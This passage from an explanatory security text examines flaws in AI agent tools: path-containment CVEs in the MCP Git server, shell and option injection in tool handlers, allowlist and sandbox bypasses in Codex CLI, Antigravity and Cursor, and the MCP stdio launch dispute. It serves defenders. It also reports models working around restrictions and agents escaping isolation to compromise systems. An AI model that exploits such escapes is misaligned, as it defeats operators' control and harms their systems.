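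Every call to these tools also includes a `repo_path` argument, which names the repository to work on. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows that the server never checked this argument against the `--repository` setting. A model could therefore name any repository that the server's account could reach, even though an operator who had set `--repository` to a folder could reasonably expect the server to stay there.

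This flaw is CVE-2025-68145. *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the repair. The server now resolves the configured repository and the requested path, following symbolic links, and runs a Git operation only if the path is within the repository.

Cyata found two more flaws in the same server:

- `git_init`, the tool that creates a repository, accepted any folder. Its designer apparently expected requests only for sensible places. The other tools needed an existing repository, which gave them a little protection, but `git_init` could turn any folder into one. The other tools could then read that folder's files into the model's context. This is CVE-2025-68143, and NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* records an unusually thorough repair: the maintainers removed the tool, since the server was only ever meant for repositories that already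 exist.
- `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed an argument straight to Git, on the assumption that it would be the name of a version. Git could read some values as command options instead, and so overwrite a file. Under the repair for this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, the server rejects any value that starts with a hyphen and confirms that the rest names a real version, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025).

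The severity scores depend on the CVSS version. NVD shows the scores GitHub assigned under version 4.0. Intruder lists the higher version 3.1 scores in *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) and in its entries for CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68144.

| Flaw | Tool or setting | Fixed in version | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` | 2025.9.25 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff`, `git_checkout` | 2025.12.18 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
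| CVE-2025-68145 | `--repository` | 2025.12.18 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

The ratings differ most for the `--repository` flaw, which is "medium" under GitHub's rating and "critical" under the 3.1 rating. This is partly because the 3.1 rating is based on an attack that needs no user involvement, while GitHub's is based on one that needs passive involvement and harms only other systems, not the server itself. GitHub's description seems closer to the truth for a tool that a model calls while a person is working with it, but an administrator who relied on GitHub's rating and patched only critical flaws would have left this one unpatched.

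The repairs took a while. Cyata sent its first report, on `repo_path` and `git_init`, on 24 June 2025, and the report had the status "informative" a day later. A second report on 6 July showed that an attacker could overwrite files and run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The CVE numbers and the last of the fixes followed on 17 December, nearly six months after the first report. (NVD's text, which predates the release, gives the fixed version as 2025.12.17. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* has the number that users need, 2025.12.18.)

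The server had the same kind of flaw twice more. The `git_add` tool, which marks files for the next record of changes, takes a list of file names. The maintainers' new check covered `repo_path` but not this list, and the library that handled the names didn't confine them to the repository either. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains, a file from outside the repository could be added to its history and then leave the computer the next time someone uploaded the project. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this flaw.

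*A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports a later, subtler case, in which `--repository` could still be escaped until version 2026.10.28. Git allows `.git` to be a small text file that gives the location of the real repository, which is useful when one project contains another. A folder inside the root can therefore lead to a repository outside it. Resolving links doesn't reveal this, because the operating system treats the file as ordinary text and only Git follows the path in it. A handler that passes paths to another program has to know enough about that program's rules to check where it will end up.

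### When one tool writes what another trusts

Cyata's most serious result needed a second tool. The settings in a repository's `.git` folder can include commands for Git to run while it processes files. Git trusts those settings, which is reasonable if only the owner can write in the folder. If text files in the Filesystem server's allowed folder are just text, it is also reasonable for the server to write to any of them, as it did. Neither condition held when an agent was connected to both servers. The agent could write text that a stranger had influenced into Git's settings, and Git would run the stranger's commands under the user's account.

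Path containment in the file tool could not have prevented this, because the tool never needed access outside its allowed folder. The danger comes from files that a model can write through any of its tools and whose contents some other tool treats as instructions from the owner. A developer who tests the Filesystem server alone sees only which files the model can write, and one who tests the Git server alone sees only which files are treated as instructions, so neither can list the files in both groups. The operator who connects the two servers could list them, but may not know that Git's settings can start programs.

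`git_init` made the overlap easy to create because it could put a `.git` folder almost anywhere, including inside the file tool's root. Removing it helped but did not eliminate the overlap, because many people point a file tool at a project that is already a repository, so the settings are in W from the start. The file tool also doesn't have to be the Filesystem server. Cyata observes that most setups had either that server or a code editor with built-in file writing, though some editors have since tightened their rules.

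This is Hardy's confused deputy split between two programs. Git has the authority to run commands as the user, and the file tool lets someone else write the instructions Git follows. The most direct fix is for file tools to refuse to write inside `.git`, but other programs also read settings from project folders. Where the work allows it, an operator can do better by giving the file tool a folder that no other program reads settings from.

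Cyata advises updating, reviewing which servers run together, and watching for `.git` folders in places that shouldn't have them. CVSS severity scores are little help with such a review because they rate flaws one at a time. Category labels don't help much either. *My Credentials, Please* screened 4,806 MCP servers and flagged 787 (16.4%) as able to reach the file system although they weren't listed in that category. An operator who looked for file access by category would have missed all of them. Many have a good reason for that access, such as a memory server that saves its notes to disk, so 787 is not a count of flaws.

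## Tools that start programs

The reference Git server does most of its work by starting another program, Git, and giving it values from the tool call. Many tools work this way. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025) explains the appeal: an existing search program is faster and better tested than one a developer would write for the purpose, and leaves less code to maintain. (RCE is remote code execution, which means running a program of one's choice on someone else's computer.)

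When a tool starts a program, a value from the tool call becomes part of a command, which creates three risks. A shell may interpret part of the value as a further command, the program may treat the value as an option, or the caller may get to choose which program starts. A developer can fix one of these problems and still have the other two.

### Text that a shell interprets

A shell is the program that runs the commands people type in a terminal window. It gives some characters a special meaning. For example, an ampersand after a command makes the shell run that command in the background and continue with whatever follows.

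Suppose a tool searches a folder of notes with ripgrep, a search program whose command is `rg`. The handler puts the pattern into a line of text and gives the line to a shell:

```python
subprocess.run(f"rg {pattern} .", shell=True)
```

The dot stands for the current folder. If the user asks for every mention of "R&D", the shell searches for "R" in the background and then tries to start a program called "D". There is probably no such program, so the user gets the wrong results. The developer assumed that a pattern could only be something to search for, but anyone who influences the pattern can put the name of a real program after the ampersand, and the shell will run it with all the permissions of the handler's account.

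The repair is to leave out the shell and give the operating system a list containing the program and its arguments:

```python
subprocess.run(["rg", pattern, "."])
```

Now ripgrep receives "R&D" as one argument and searches for it.

Some developers still use a shell but filter the command text before passing it on. Ben Simon (2026), in *GuardFall*, found that these filters in several popular open-source coding agents let through commands they should block, because the shell rewrites the text after the filter has checked it.

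The same mistake turns up in code that opens web addresses, which often contain ampersands. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids MCP clients from opening a server's login page through a shell, because a hostile server could supply an address containing text that the shell would run as a command.

### Values that a program reads as options

Most command-line programs accept options, which usually start with a hyphen and change what the program does. Suppose the user wants to find every mention of `--help` in a project's documentation. The search pattern is a string, so it passes the schema check, and the handler starts ripgrep without a shell. But ripgrep treats `--help` as an option and prints its help text instead of searching.

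Trail of Bits suggests that testers ask an agent to search with `--help` as the pattern and see what comes back. This is a good test because it does no damage. If the program returns its help text, the handler has failed, because its author assumed that the program would treat any pattern as text to search for. Other options can overwrite a file or start a second program, so a handler that fails this test may have a serious flaw.

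The usual repair is a separator made of two hyphens:

```python
subprocess.run(["rg", "--", pattern, "."])
```

By convention, `--` marks the end of the options, and the program treats everything after it as an ordinary value. The handler can still pass its own options if the developer puts them before the separator.

The separator only stops values that come after it from being read as options. Suppose the tool also lets the model choose how many lines to show around each match. That number belongs to an option, so it has to go before the separator, and the handler should first check that it is a whole number within a sensible range. This kind of fix doesn't work for a tool with an argument for "extra options", because the caller is supposed to supply options.

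Some programs don't follow the convention. `echo` prints the two hyphens like any other text. `find`, which looks for files by name or date, accepts the separator but still reads a later word that starts with a hyphen as part of its search conditions. Git uses `--` to separate version names from file names, so a version name can't go after it. Git marks the end of options with `--end-of-options` instead. Another fix is to reject version names that start with a hyphen, as the reference Git server now does.

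For file names, a simpler remedy is for the handler to put `./`, which means "in this folder", in front of a relative name. `--help` then becomes `./--help`, which doesn't start with a hyphen. Neither this prefix nor the separator checks where a path leads, so the handler still needs path containment.

### Lists of safe commands

Agents that can run commands usually ask the user first. To reduce interruptions, developers often keep a list of "safe" commands that need no approval. The example list in Trail of Bits' article contains `find`, `grep`, `rg`, `ls`, `cat` and `git`. The dispatcher compares the requested program's name with the list and does not check the rest of the command.

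The company got three popular agents to run code that no user had approved, with a single prompt in each case. It did not name the products because their makers were still dealing with the reports.

The first agent's list included a command that runs a project's tests. One option of that command names another program to run them with, so the approved program started an unapproved one. The second agent's developers had blocked the best-known options of this kind and required approval for creating files, but two commands on their list still accepted any option, and together they could create a file and run it. The third agent had a separate handler for each command instead of a list. Its search handler left out the separator, so a search expression could act as an option.

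A list of allowed program names is safe only if each name shows what the program will do. With ordinary arguments, it more or less does, since `find` finds files. But `find` also has an option that starts other programs. Programmers wrote tools like this for people who could already run any program, so they had no reason to leave the option out. It became dangerous when developers let a model use `find` but not other programs.

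Filtering the options is hard to do well. Blocking all of them would make the commands nearly useless, while blocking only the dangerous ones requires a developer to know every option of every program on the list, and later versions of those programs may add more. Volunteers maintain public catalogues listing hundreds of ordinary programs that can start other programs or write files.

Trail of Bits considers it significantly better to write one handler per command. The developer writes the options, and the model supplies only values, such as a pattern and a folder. The developer thus lists what is permitted instead of what is prohibited, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and can check the input in one place. Developers can get this wrong too, as the third agent shows, but fixing it took one extra argument in one handler. Fixing the first two agents would have required reviewing every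 option of every listed command.

The company still ranks handlers second, after sandboxing, which restricts the tool's access to the rest of the machine. Handlers and lists depend on the developer anticipating what a program can do with its arguments, while a sandbox limits the damage when the developer has missed something. Good handlers are still necessary with a sandbox, because an agent that edits a project needs permission to change its files, and a misread option can damage those files inside the sandbox. The company also concedes that sandbox permissions must be configured carefully.

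Trail of Bits believes that such flaws are common in agents that run commands. Three products can't establish that, especially as the article doesn't give the number of products that resisted. But the argument against lists of program names doesn't depend on how common the flaws are, because it follows from how the listed programs work.

### The MCP launch setting

A search handler always starts the same program, and leaving out the shell and adding a separator help keep the caller from starting another. These measures don't help when a tool lets the caller choose the program, because the caller can simply name a different one.

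The dispute over this mistake concerns a setting in MCP. For a stdio connection, the client has to know which program to start as the server:

```json
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["notes_server.py"]
}
```

MCP's official software kits start whatever program the setting specifies. If the command is `date`, the kit runs `date`, which prints the date and stops. The client then reports an error because it received no MCP message, but the program has already run.

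On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security published this as a flaw in MCP itself. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures to affected projects, 10 CVE numbers and commands run successfully on six live services. The table has ten rows, but two products share a CVE number, probably because of a misprint. At the time, the company listed three of the ten products as patched.

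Anthropic had already rejected the claim. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX Security, quotes Anthropic's answer after the first contact on 7 January: "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another answer, in which Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Both quotations come from OX Security's report. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic had made no public statement of its own by 1 May and didn't reply to a request for comment.

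Anthropic changed the written policy on MCP's security nine days after OX Security's first message, adding a warning to use stdio adapters with caution and leaving developers to check inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now explains that a client and the server it starts may have equal privileges on the machine. The kits don't protect either from the other, because a hostile server can already run code once someone has started it, and a hostile client already controls the process it started. The policy adds that stdio "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants a server to have fewer privileges must enforce that separately.

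### While only the operator can write it

Anthropic's position is sound for a personal computer. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has maintained MCP since Anthropic donated it in December 2025, says the protocol was originally designed for one application connecting to a local server process. In that arrangement, the person who writes the launch setting owns the machine and can already run any program on it from a terminal, so starting `date` through MCP gives them no new ability.

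Many other developer tools work the same way. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026), the co-founder of a security company, gives the example of Jupyter, an interactive coding program used by data scientists. Since about 2015, Jupyter has read a settings file with almost the same contents, a list of words that form a command, and nobody has called that a critical flaw. Git, npm and Visual Studio Code also run commands that they find in files. Hirschberg ranks MCP about midway among such tools because popular clients ask the user to approve each server and then need a restart, while some of the other tools don't ask for approval.

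Hirschberg also points out that the designers of all these tools expected a person to review a settings file before the tool acted on it, but that a coding agent can now write the file itself, possibly because of something it read on a web page.

### When someone else can write it

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four applications in which the setting was open to people who had no right to run programs on the machine. The researchers could run commands on the machine in all four cases.

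| Application | Who could set the command | What the developers relied on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta, a hosted agent service | Any logged-in customer | The settings page offered only network connections | Refuse stdio settings on the server |
| Langflow, IBM's tool for building agents | Anyone who could reach the server | People would run it on their own computers | Require a login and reserve the setting for administrators |
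| Flowise, a similar tool | Users who could configure MCP | A list of permitted commands | Switch stdio off |
| Windsurf, a code editor | The author of a web page the agent read | Only the user would change the settings file | Show the command and wait for approval |

Letta's settings page didn't offer stdio, but its server still accepted a stdio setting from anyone who edited the page's request. The mistake is similar to the one in Answer.AI's test, where a model called a function that nobody had offered it. Langflow was meant for local use, but OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet.

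Flowise's developers knew that letting a caller start any program was dangerous, so they removed special characters and allowed only a list of programs they considered safe. They overlooked the options those programs accept. One permitted program, `npx`, has an option that runs any command it is given.

A second Flowise flaw, CVE-2026-40933, involved the workflow files that users share, which can include a launch setting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* reports that importing someone else's file was enough to start the command in that setting, before the user had saved, run or approved anything. The false assumption was that whoever imports a workflow also wrote it. Flowise added further checks on commands and arguments, but Obsidian Security, which analysed the flaw, found ways around those too. It advises turning stdio off unless it is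 definitely needed and connecting to servers over a network instead, so that Flowise has no program to start.

These cases undermine Anthropic's reply about permission. That reply fits code editors, where a person can refuse a change to a settings file. On a hosted service such as Letta, the user who approves the command may be the attacker. OX Security reports that Windsurf changed the file and ran the new command without further action by the user (CVE-2026-30615). Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI require some user action, but VentureBeat objects that clicking "approve" isn't informed consent if the user isn't told that the edit will start a program.

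The figure of 200,000 servers is much weaker evidence than the individual cases. According to VentureBeat, the researchers extrapolated it from about 7,000 servers they found at public addresses with stdio active. Such a server is in danger from this setting only if a stranger can write the setting, and a public address alone doesn't establish that. The number of servers in danger could therefore be far lower. The six live services are stronger evidence because the researchers ran commands on them.

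### What MCP requires, and what it could require

MCP has had a rule about launch commands since before OX Security began its research in November 2025. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed it in July of that year, and it is now final. It covers clients that let a user install a local server with one click, for instance from a link. Before running anything, the client must:

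- show the exact command with all its arguments, without cutting it short;
- warn that the operation may be dangerous;
- get the user's explicit approval, and stop if the user declines.

The Model Context Protocol's guidance repeats these requirements. It also recommends, but does not require, that clients run local servers in a sandbox with few privileges. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may still approve a malicious command, and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate.

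The rule covers cases where a stranger sends a user a link. It wouldn't have helped Letta or Langflow, where the setting arrived in a web request and the machine's owner wasn't there to ask. The guidance does discuss a related case, where a separate proxy program starts servers on a client's behalf. It describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" but warns that an attacker who takes over the client can use the proxy to start any program. It recommends sandboxing for proxies and extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

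OX Security wanted the kits themselves to change. It proposed, among other things, a list of permitted commands, but its own successful attack on Flowise makes that hard to recommend. People commonly start MCP servers with general-purpose programs such as `python` and `npx`, so a list would either include these and permit almost anything, or exclude them and break many legitimate servers. VentureBeat presents the same argument as the strongest technical case for leaving MCP unchanged, saying that restrictions would either stop stdio from working as intended or move the problem into the program it starts.

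Another proposal would require developers to set a switch with "unsafe" in its name before their application could pass in arbitrary commands. The switch wouldn't block attacks on applications where it was set, but it would make the developer of a service like Letta consider who could supply the command, and reviewers could search for the word. That seems worth a small inconvenience. The mistake appeared in many independent projects, which suggests that a warning in a policy document doesn't reach the people who need it.

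The main fix still belongs in the applications, because only their developers know who their users are. OX Security advises them to let users choose only from commands that the operator has configured in advance. For example, the operator could save the setting above as "notes". When a user or model asks for "notes", the application looks up both the program and its arguments. Callers don't supply any part of the command, so they can't add an option to it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* mentions that GitHub's installation process withstood OX Security's tests, so developers can build a working safeguard on top of the existing kits.

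Code editors need a different approach because their users legitimately add new servers. Hirschberg recommends copying direnv, a tool that loads settings from a file when a user enters a folder. Direnv ties the user's approval to a fingerprint of the file's contents, so after any edit, including one by an agent, the user must approve the file again.

### Langflow

Langflow shows how many ways there are to reach the same setting. IBM and others published at least seven further flaws in its handling of launch settings between July and October 2026. Five of them involve clear assumptions:

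| Flaw | What the developers apparently relied on | Last affected version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12940 | A list of forbidden environment variables was complete | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-17623 | The command in a launch setting would be a suitable one | 1.10.3 |
| CVE-2026-17626 | A filter caught every dangerous option of Docker, a program that runs others in containers | 1.10.3 |
| CVE-2026-9077 | Only callers on the same machine could add servers to a code editor's settings | 1.10.3 |
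| CVE-2026-81941 | Two administrator-only controls covered every way to run code | 1.11.5 |

Environment variables are named values that a program inherits when it starts, and some change how a shell behaves. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) records that Langflow's list of forbidden variables omitted three of these, which let people without an account run code on the server. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin of 31 July, describes three more flaws. These required an account and let its holder run commands, read or change files on the host, or plant a launch setting in someone's code editor. The bulletin recommends version 1.11.0 or newer.

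OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81941* explains that even after that upgrade, an ordinary user of versions up to 1.11.5 could run commands by building a workflow with a stdio server component. The two controls that should have restricted this to administrators didn't apply to that component. The fix is to enforce both controls when Langflow starts the program, whichever component requests it.

IBM's *MCP Server Configuration Validator Bypass via File Upload API* describes a similar gap. Langflow validated launch settings that arrived through its MCP interface, but not the same settings in an uploaded file. The developers had assumed that settings would arrive only through the interface. Checking them at launch would have covered both routes, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. A related flaw, CVE-2026-105740, followed on 5 October. *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0* lists it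 as allowing a logged-in user to execute commands through stdio.

IBM's bulletin of 28 October concerns a related error that wasn't caused by the launch setting. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes two critical flaws in versions up to 1.12.8. In the first, CVE-2026-93680, Langflow gave an administrator's session to anyone who asked for one, because automatic login was on by default. Automatic login is convenient on a personal computer, where only the owner can connect. In the second, CVE-2026-110186, a stranger with such a session could use Langflow's MCP tools to create a workflow containing Python code, which Langflow would run.

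The false assumption here was that everyone who can reach the server is its operator. Stricter checks on launch commands would have made no difference, because Langflow is designed to let administrators run code. OX Security had reported in January that anyone could obtain a session without logging in, and had used one to reach the launch setting. Earlier fixes made these sessions expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them.

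Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turns automatic login off by default in the official packages. IBM offers no other remedy. Operators who relied on automatic login have to prepare their accounts for passwords before upgrading, or they may lock themselves out. By early November, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack through either flaw. Criminals had, however, used an older Langflow flaw, also a missing login check, in ransomware campaigns.

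## Sandboxes whose limits can be set from inside

A sandbox can limit the damage when a handler fails, but developers have also made closed-world assumptions when building and configuring sandboxes. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, for example, the model could choose which folder it was allowed to change.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is a set of limits on a running program, which the operating system usually enforces. A trusted launcher sets the limits before the program starts, and they also apply to any other programs it starts. They can cover:

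- files, meaning which folders the program may read and which it may change;
- the network, meaning whether it may contact other computers, and which ones;
- processes, meaning which programs it may start and which running programs it may control.

Path containment can also keep a tool in one folder, but it checks only one argument, and the handler's author has to remember to include the check and write it correctly. A sandbox applies every time the program opens a file. If the handler behind `read_file` had no check but ran in a sandbox that allowed only the project folder, the operating system would refuse to open `../accounts/budget.txt`.

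A sandbox works only if whatever is inside it can't choose the limits, and if every risky action is checked against them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies this condition to agents. A user, an administrator or a developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads may loosen it. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks every action against the policy before it runs. The paper treats the model as untrusted however well its developers trained it, just as an operating system must handle hostile programs. Any part of the sandbox that accepts requests from the model must therefore withstand bad ones.

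A model can go past its limits without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools, with minimal real-world effects. In a separate review of internal tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox tooling, but it did find models exploiting configuration mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions a more serious incident at OpenAI, in which agents with reduced safeguards got around their isolation during internal tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

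### A limit taken from the tool call

Every command runs in a working directory, the folder where it looks for files by default. A model that wants to run the tests in a subfolder has a good reason to name that subfolder in its call. Codex CLI's sandbox was supposed to allow changes only in the folder where the user had started the session. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead use the working directory that the model supplied, even if it was somewhere else on the disk. In outline, the flaw and its repair look like this:

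```
writable_area = call.working_directory   # up to 0.38.0
writable_area = session.start_folder     # from 0.39.0
```

The developers apparently assumed that the working directory would always be inside the user's folder. But the model could choose the working directory, and the limit moved with it, so the model could change files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission to do so. This could also happen if the model named the wrong folder by accident.

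The flaw did not affect the sandbox's block on network access, so a command still couldn't upload what it found. It could, however, change a file that another program would later run. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, which is "high".

OpenAI published its advisory on 19 September 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), version 0.39.0 resolves the boundary's path and checks that it comes from the folder where the user started the session. The model can still choose where a command runs, but that choice no longer changes where the command can write. Users of the Codex editor extension needed version 0.4.12.

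The reference Git server did not enforce the limit its operator had set. Codex CLI did enforce a limit but let the model set it, a flaw that is harder to notice in testing. A tester who tries to write outside the writable area will see the sandbox block the write. To find the flaw, the tester has to change the working directory and check whether the writable area moves with it.

### A search that ran outside the sandbox

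Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, has a Secure Mode that restricts network access, prevents changes outside the project folder and runs commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a built-in tool that escaped all of these restrictions. The tool starts a separate search program to find files by name. Antigravity treated this as a built-in tool call, not a shell command, so the search ran before Secure Mode's limits applied.

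The designers seem to have assumed that a search could do nothing but search, so only shell commands needed confining. But the handler didn't put a separator before the file-name pattern, so the search program could read the pattern as an option. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, used this to start another program while Secure Mode was on and automatic execution was off. Inside the sandbox, the same mistake would have done much less harm, since the second program would have had restricted network access and could have changed only the project's files.

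One repair is to add the separator and check the pattern, which fixes this tool. The other is to sandbox every program that any tool starts, which also protects against mistakes in tools that nobody has examined yet. Lisichkin argues that the industry should move toward the second. Google received the report on 7 January 2026, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and later paid a reward. Lisichkin doesn't say which repair Google chose.

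Codex CLI had a similar exception. Pillar Security found that commands on its "safe" list ran outside the sandbox as well as without approval. The developers had treated approval and sandboxing as a single decision. It may be sensible not to ask the user to approve a command that normally only reads files, but that doesn't justify running it outside the sandbox, since a harmless command will usually work just as well inside.

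### Files that take effect outside

An action can also get past a sandbox after a delay. The agent writes a file inside the project folder, as it is allowed to do, and a program outside the sandbox later acts on what the file contains. Git's settings, which can start programs, are one example of such a file. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and four of them worked this way:

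| Product | What the agent could write | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The copy of Python in a project's folder | The editor's Python extension, when it looked for installed versions | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git's data, in a folder with a name other than `.git` | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings for hooks, which are commands that run at set moments | The part of the editor that runs hooks | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
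| Antigravity | A list of tasks for the editor | The editor | Google rated it hard to exploit |

The shared assumption was that an agent that can write only inside the project can't affect anything outside it. This was never quite true of software projects, which have long contained files with instructions for building and testing them. As a result, commands ran without a sandbox even though the agent had stayed within its limits.

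Cohen and colleagues recommend that editors ask for approval before an agent changes such a file, and that helper programs run under the same limits as the agent where possible. The second measure is more dependable because it doesn't require a complete list of dangerous files. The sandbox rules in the second row of the table identified Git's data by its path, so they didn't cover a folder with a different name.

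Two of the other findings concerned what a program could reach from inside the sandbox. In Antigravity, the profile for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, allowed everything except a list of prohibited operations. Its designers assumed the list was complete, but it left out system features that could start programs outside the sandbox. The fix is to refuse everything by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent could contact Docker, which runs with wide permissions and can start programs on request. Limits on the agent's process don't apply to work that Docker does for it, so a sandbox should block access to Docker unless the task needs it. The researchers list the Docker problem as fixed.

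Google downgraded both Antigravity findings in this series because an attacker would first have to get someone to trust a project containing hidden instructions. That is a fair reason to repair other flaws first, but a weaker reason to tolerate a gap in Secure Mode, which people are most likely to turn on when they don't fully trust a project. Pillar Security sells a product that monitors for this kind of hand-over between programs, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. That interest doesn't undermine the individual findings, since the makers of Cursor and Codex changed their software in response.

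### A relay that trusted the wrong sign

Some tools have to stay outside the sandbox. If an agent needs to publish a website, for example, it is safer to keep the password in an outside tool and let the agent request publication than to put the password in the sandbox. Some component then has to pass requests across the boundary and decide which ones to accept.

The web-hosting company Vercel makes such a component as part of its AI SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Two of its packages run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox and connect them to tools on the host machine outside it. Each package has a relay for the agent's requests, which needed to accept requests only from one helper script. As a fallback, the relay checked the command line that started the requesting process and accepted the request if the helper's file path appeared in it.

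A command line is poor evidence of identity because whoever starts a process chooses it. The false assumption that only the helper would have that path in its command line made the relay a confused deputy. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, on the Codex package, and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, on the OpenCode package, both report that other code in the sandbox could use any tool the host offered, including tools that look up secrets, deploy software or control cloud services, even though the model had requested nothing.

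An attack had three preconditions:

- The system ran on Linux.
- A session was active and the host offered it at least one tool.
- Hostile code was already running in the sandbox.

The last of these is less demanding than it sounds, because a sandbox exists to hold code that may be hostile. NVD's examples are a malicious dependency (a package of other people's code that a project relies on) and a build script. A coding agent may well run both during routine work. GitHub scored each flaw 6.3, or "medium", with most of the harm affecting systems outside the sandbox.

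Vercel removed the fallback in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The repaired relay works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the bridge between the agent and the host observes the request.
2. This creates an authorisation for that tool with exactly those inputs, valid once and for a short time.
3. The relay accepts a request only if it matches an unused authorisation.

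After the repair, a hostile process that got in first could make only the call the model had already requested. The repair doesn't check whether that request was a good one, so a model under a stranger's influence can still get a call authorised. For people who could not update at once, the advisories suggested keeping untrusted projects and dependencies out of these sandboxes, or offering only harmless tools from the host.

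The official description of CVE-2026-64650 mistakenly names the OpenCode package. Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) lists the affected product as `@ai-sdk/harness-codex`.

Approvals can have the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Development Kit treated confirmations in a session's history as genuine, so anyone who could add events to that history could run unauthorised tools. Software can close this gap by matching each confirmation to the original call.

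### When a task needs wider limits

Limits that can't be changed from inside the sandbox are awkward for an agent whose tasks vary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent may summarise notes and then reorganise a photo collection. A single set of limits that covers both tasks will be too wide for each.

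Someone therefore has to adjust the limits. Letting the model do it would repeat the mistake in Codex CLI, even though the model has information about what it will try next. The user can widen the limits instead but may not understand the request, and the paper lists human error among the things a secure design has to allow for.

The paper proposes having software translate the user's request into a precise policy and then formally proving that the policy enforces what the user intended. If a model does the translating, it should presumably see the user's words but no web pages or documents, because a stranger could use those to influence the limits. Even then, tasks change as an agent learns more, and a request such as "sort out my expenses" leaves unclear which folders it covers. The paper treats translating a user's words into a correct policy as an unsolved research problem. For now,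 a fixed limit that only the user can widen, like the one in the repaired Codex CLI, is cruder but much easier to check.

### Harm within the limits

A sound sandbox would have made many of the flaws in file tools matter little, so developers might reasonably ask why they should repair handlers at all. If the reference Filesystem server had run in a sandbox that allowed only its root, the operating system would have refused to open the neighbouring folder or follow the link outside. Because the system applies the limit at the moment of opening, it would also have closed the gap between checking a path and opening it. A Git server sandboxed in the same way could not have opened a repository outside its allowed directory, whatever path the `repo_path` argument named.

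But a sandbox has to permit whatever the work requires, and the operating system can't distinguish good edits to a project from bad ones.

Information is even harder to confine. Suppose an operator gives a file tool access to the project folder but not to the network, and a web tool access to the network but not to any files. Even if both sandboxes work correctly, the model can read `notes.txt` with the first tool and include part of it in a web request with the second. The text passes through the model's context, which neither sandbox covers.

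*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, and in at least six the agent also had more access than it needed, which a tighter sandbox could have reduced. The researchers picked these attacks as representative, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each problem is. In one attack, a web page or document could plant instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The feature's designers had relied on memories reflecting only the user's preferences. Keeping outside text out of the memory would have prevented this. Limiting the servers the app could contact would have reduced the harm, but cutting off the network altogether would have stopped the app from working.

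The paper's remedy is information flow control, in which software labels sensitive data and tracks where it goes. This tracking can be precise in ordinary programs, but a model combines everything in its context, so once it has read a secret, any text it writes might contain part of that secret. Labelling all of that text as secret would be safe, but it would also block harmless web searches.

A sandbox also cannot determine who is entitled to what. The shop's support agent needs access to the order database, and its sandbox does not distinguish one customer's orders from another's.

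## Browser tools and services on the local machine

A web browser holds its user's logins to a bank, a mailbox and a shop, and it runs code from any website the user opens. Browser makers have spent decades developing rules to keep that code away from those logins. The rules apply to pages and their code, not to an agent that reads one page and then decides which to open next. They also give limited protection to developers' tools that accept any connection from the same computer.

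### How a browser keeps websites apart

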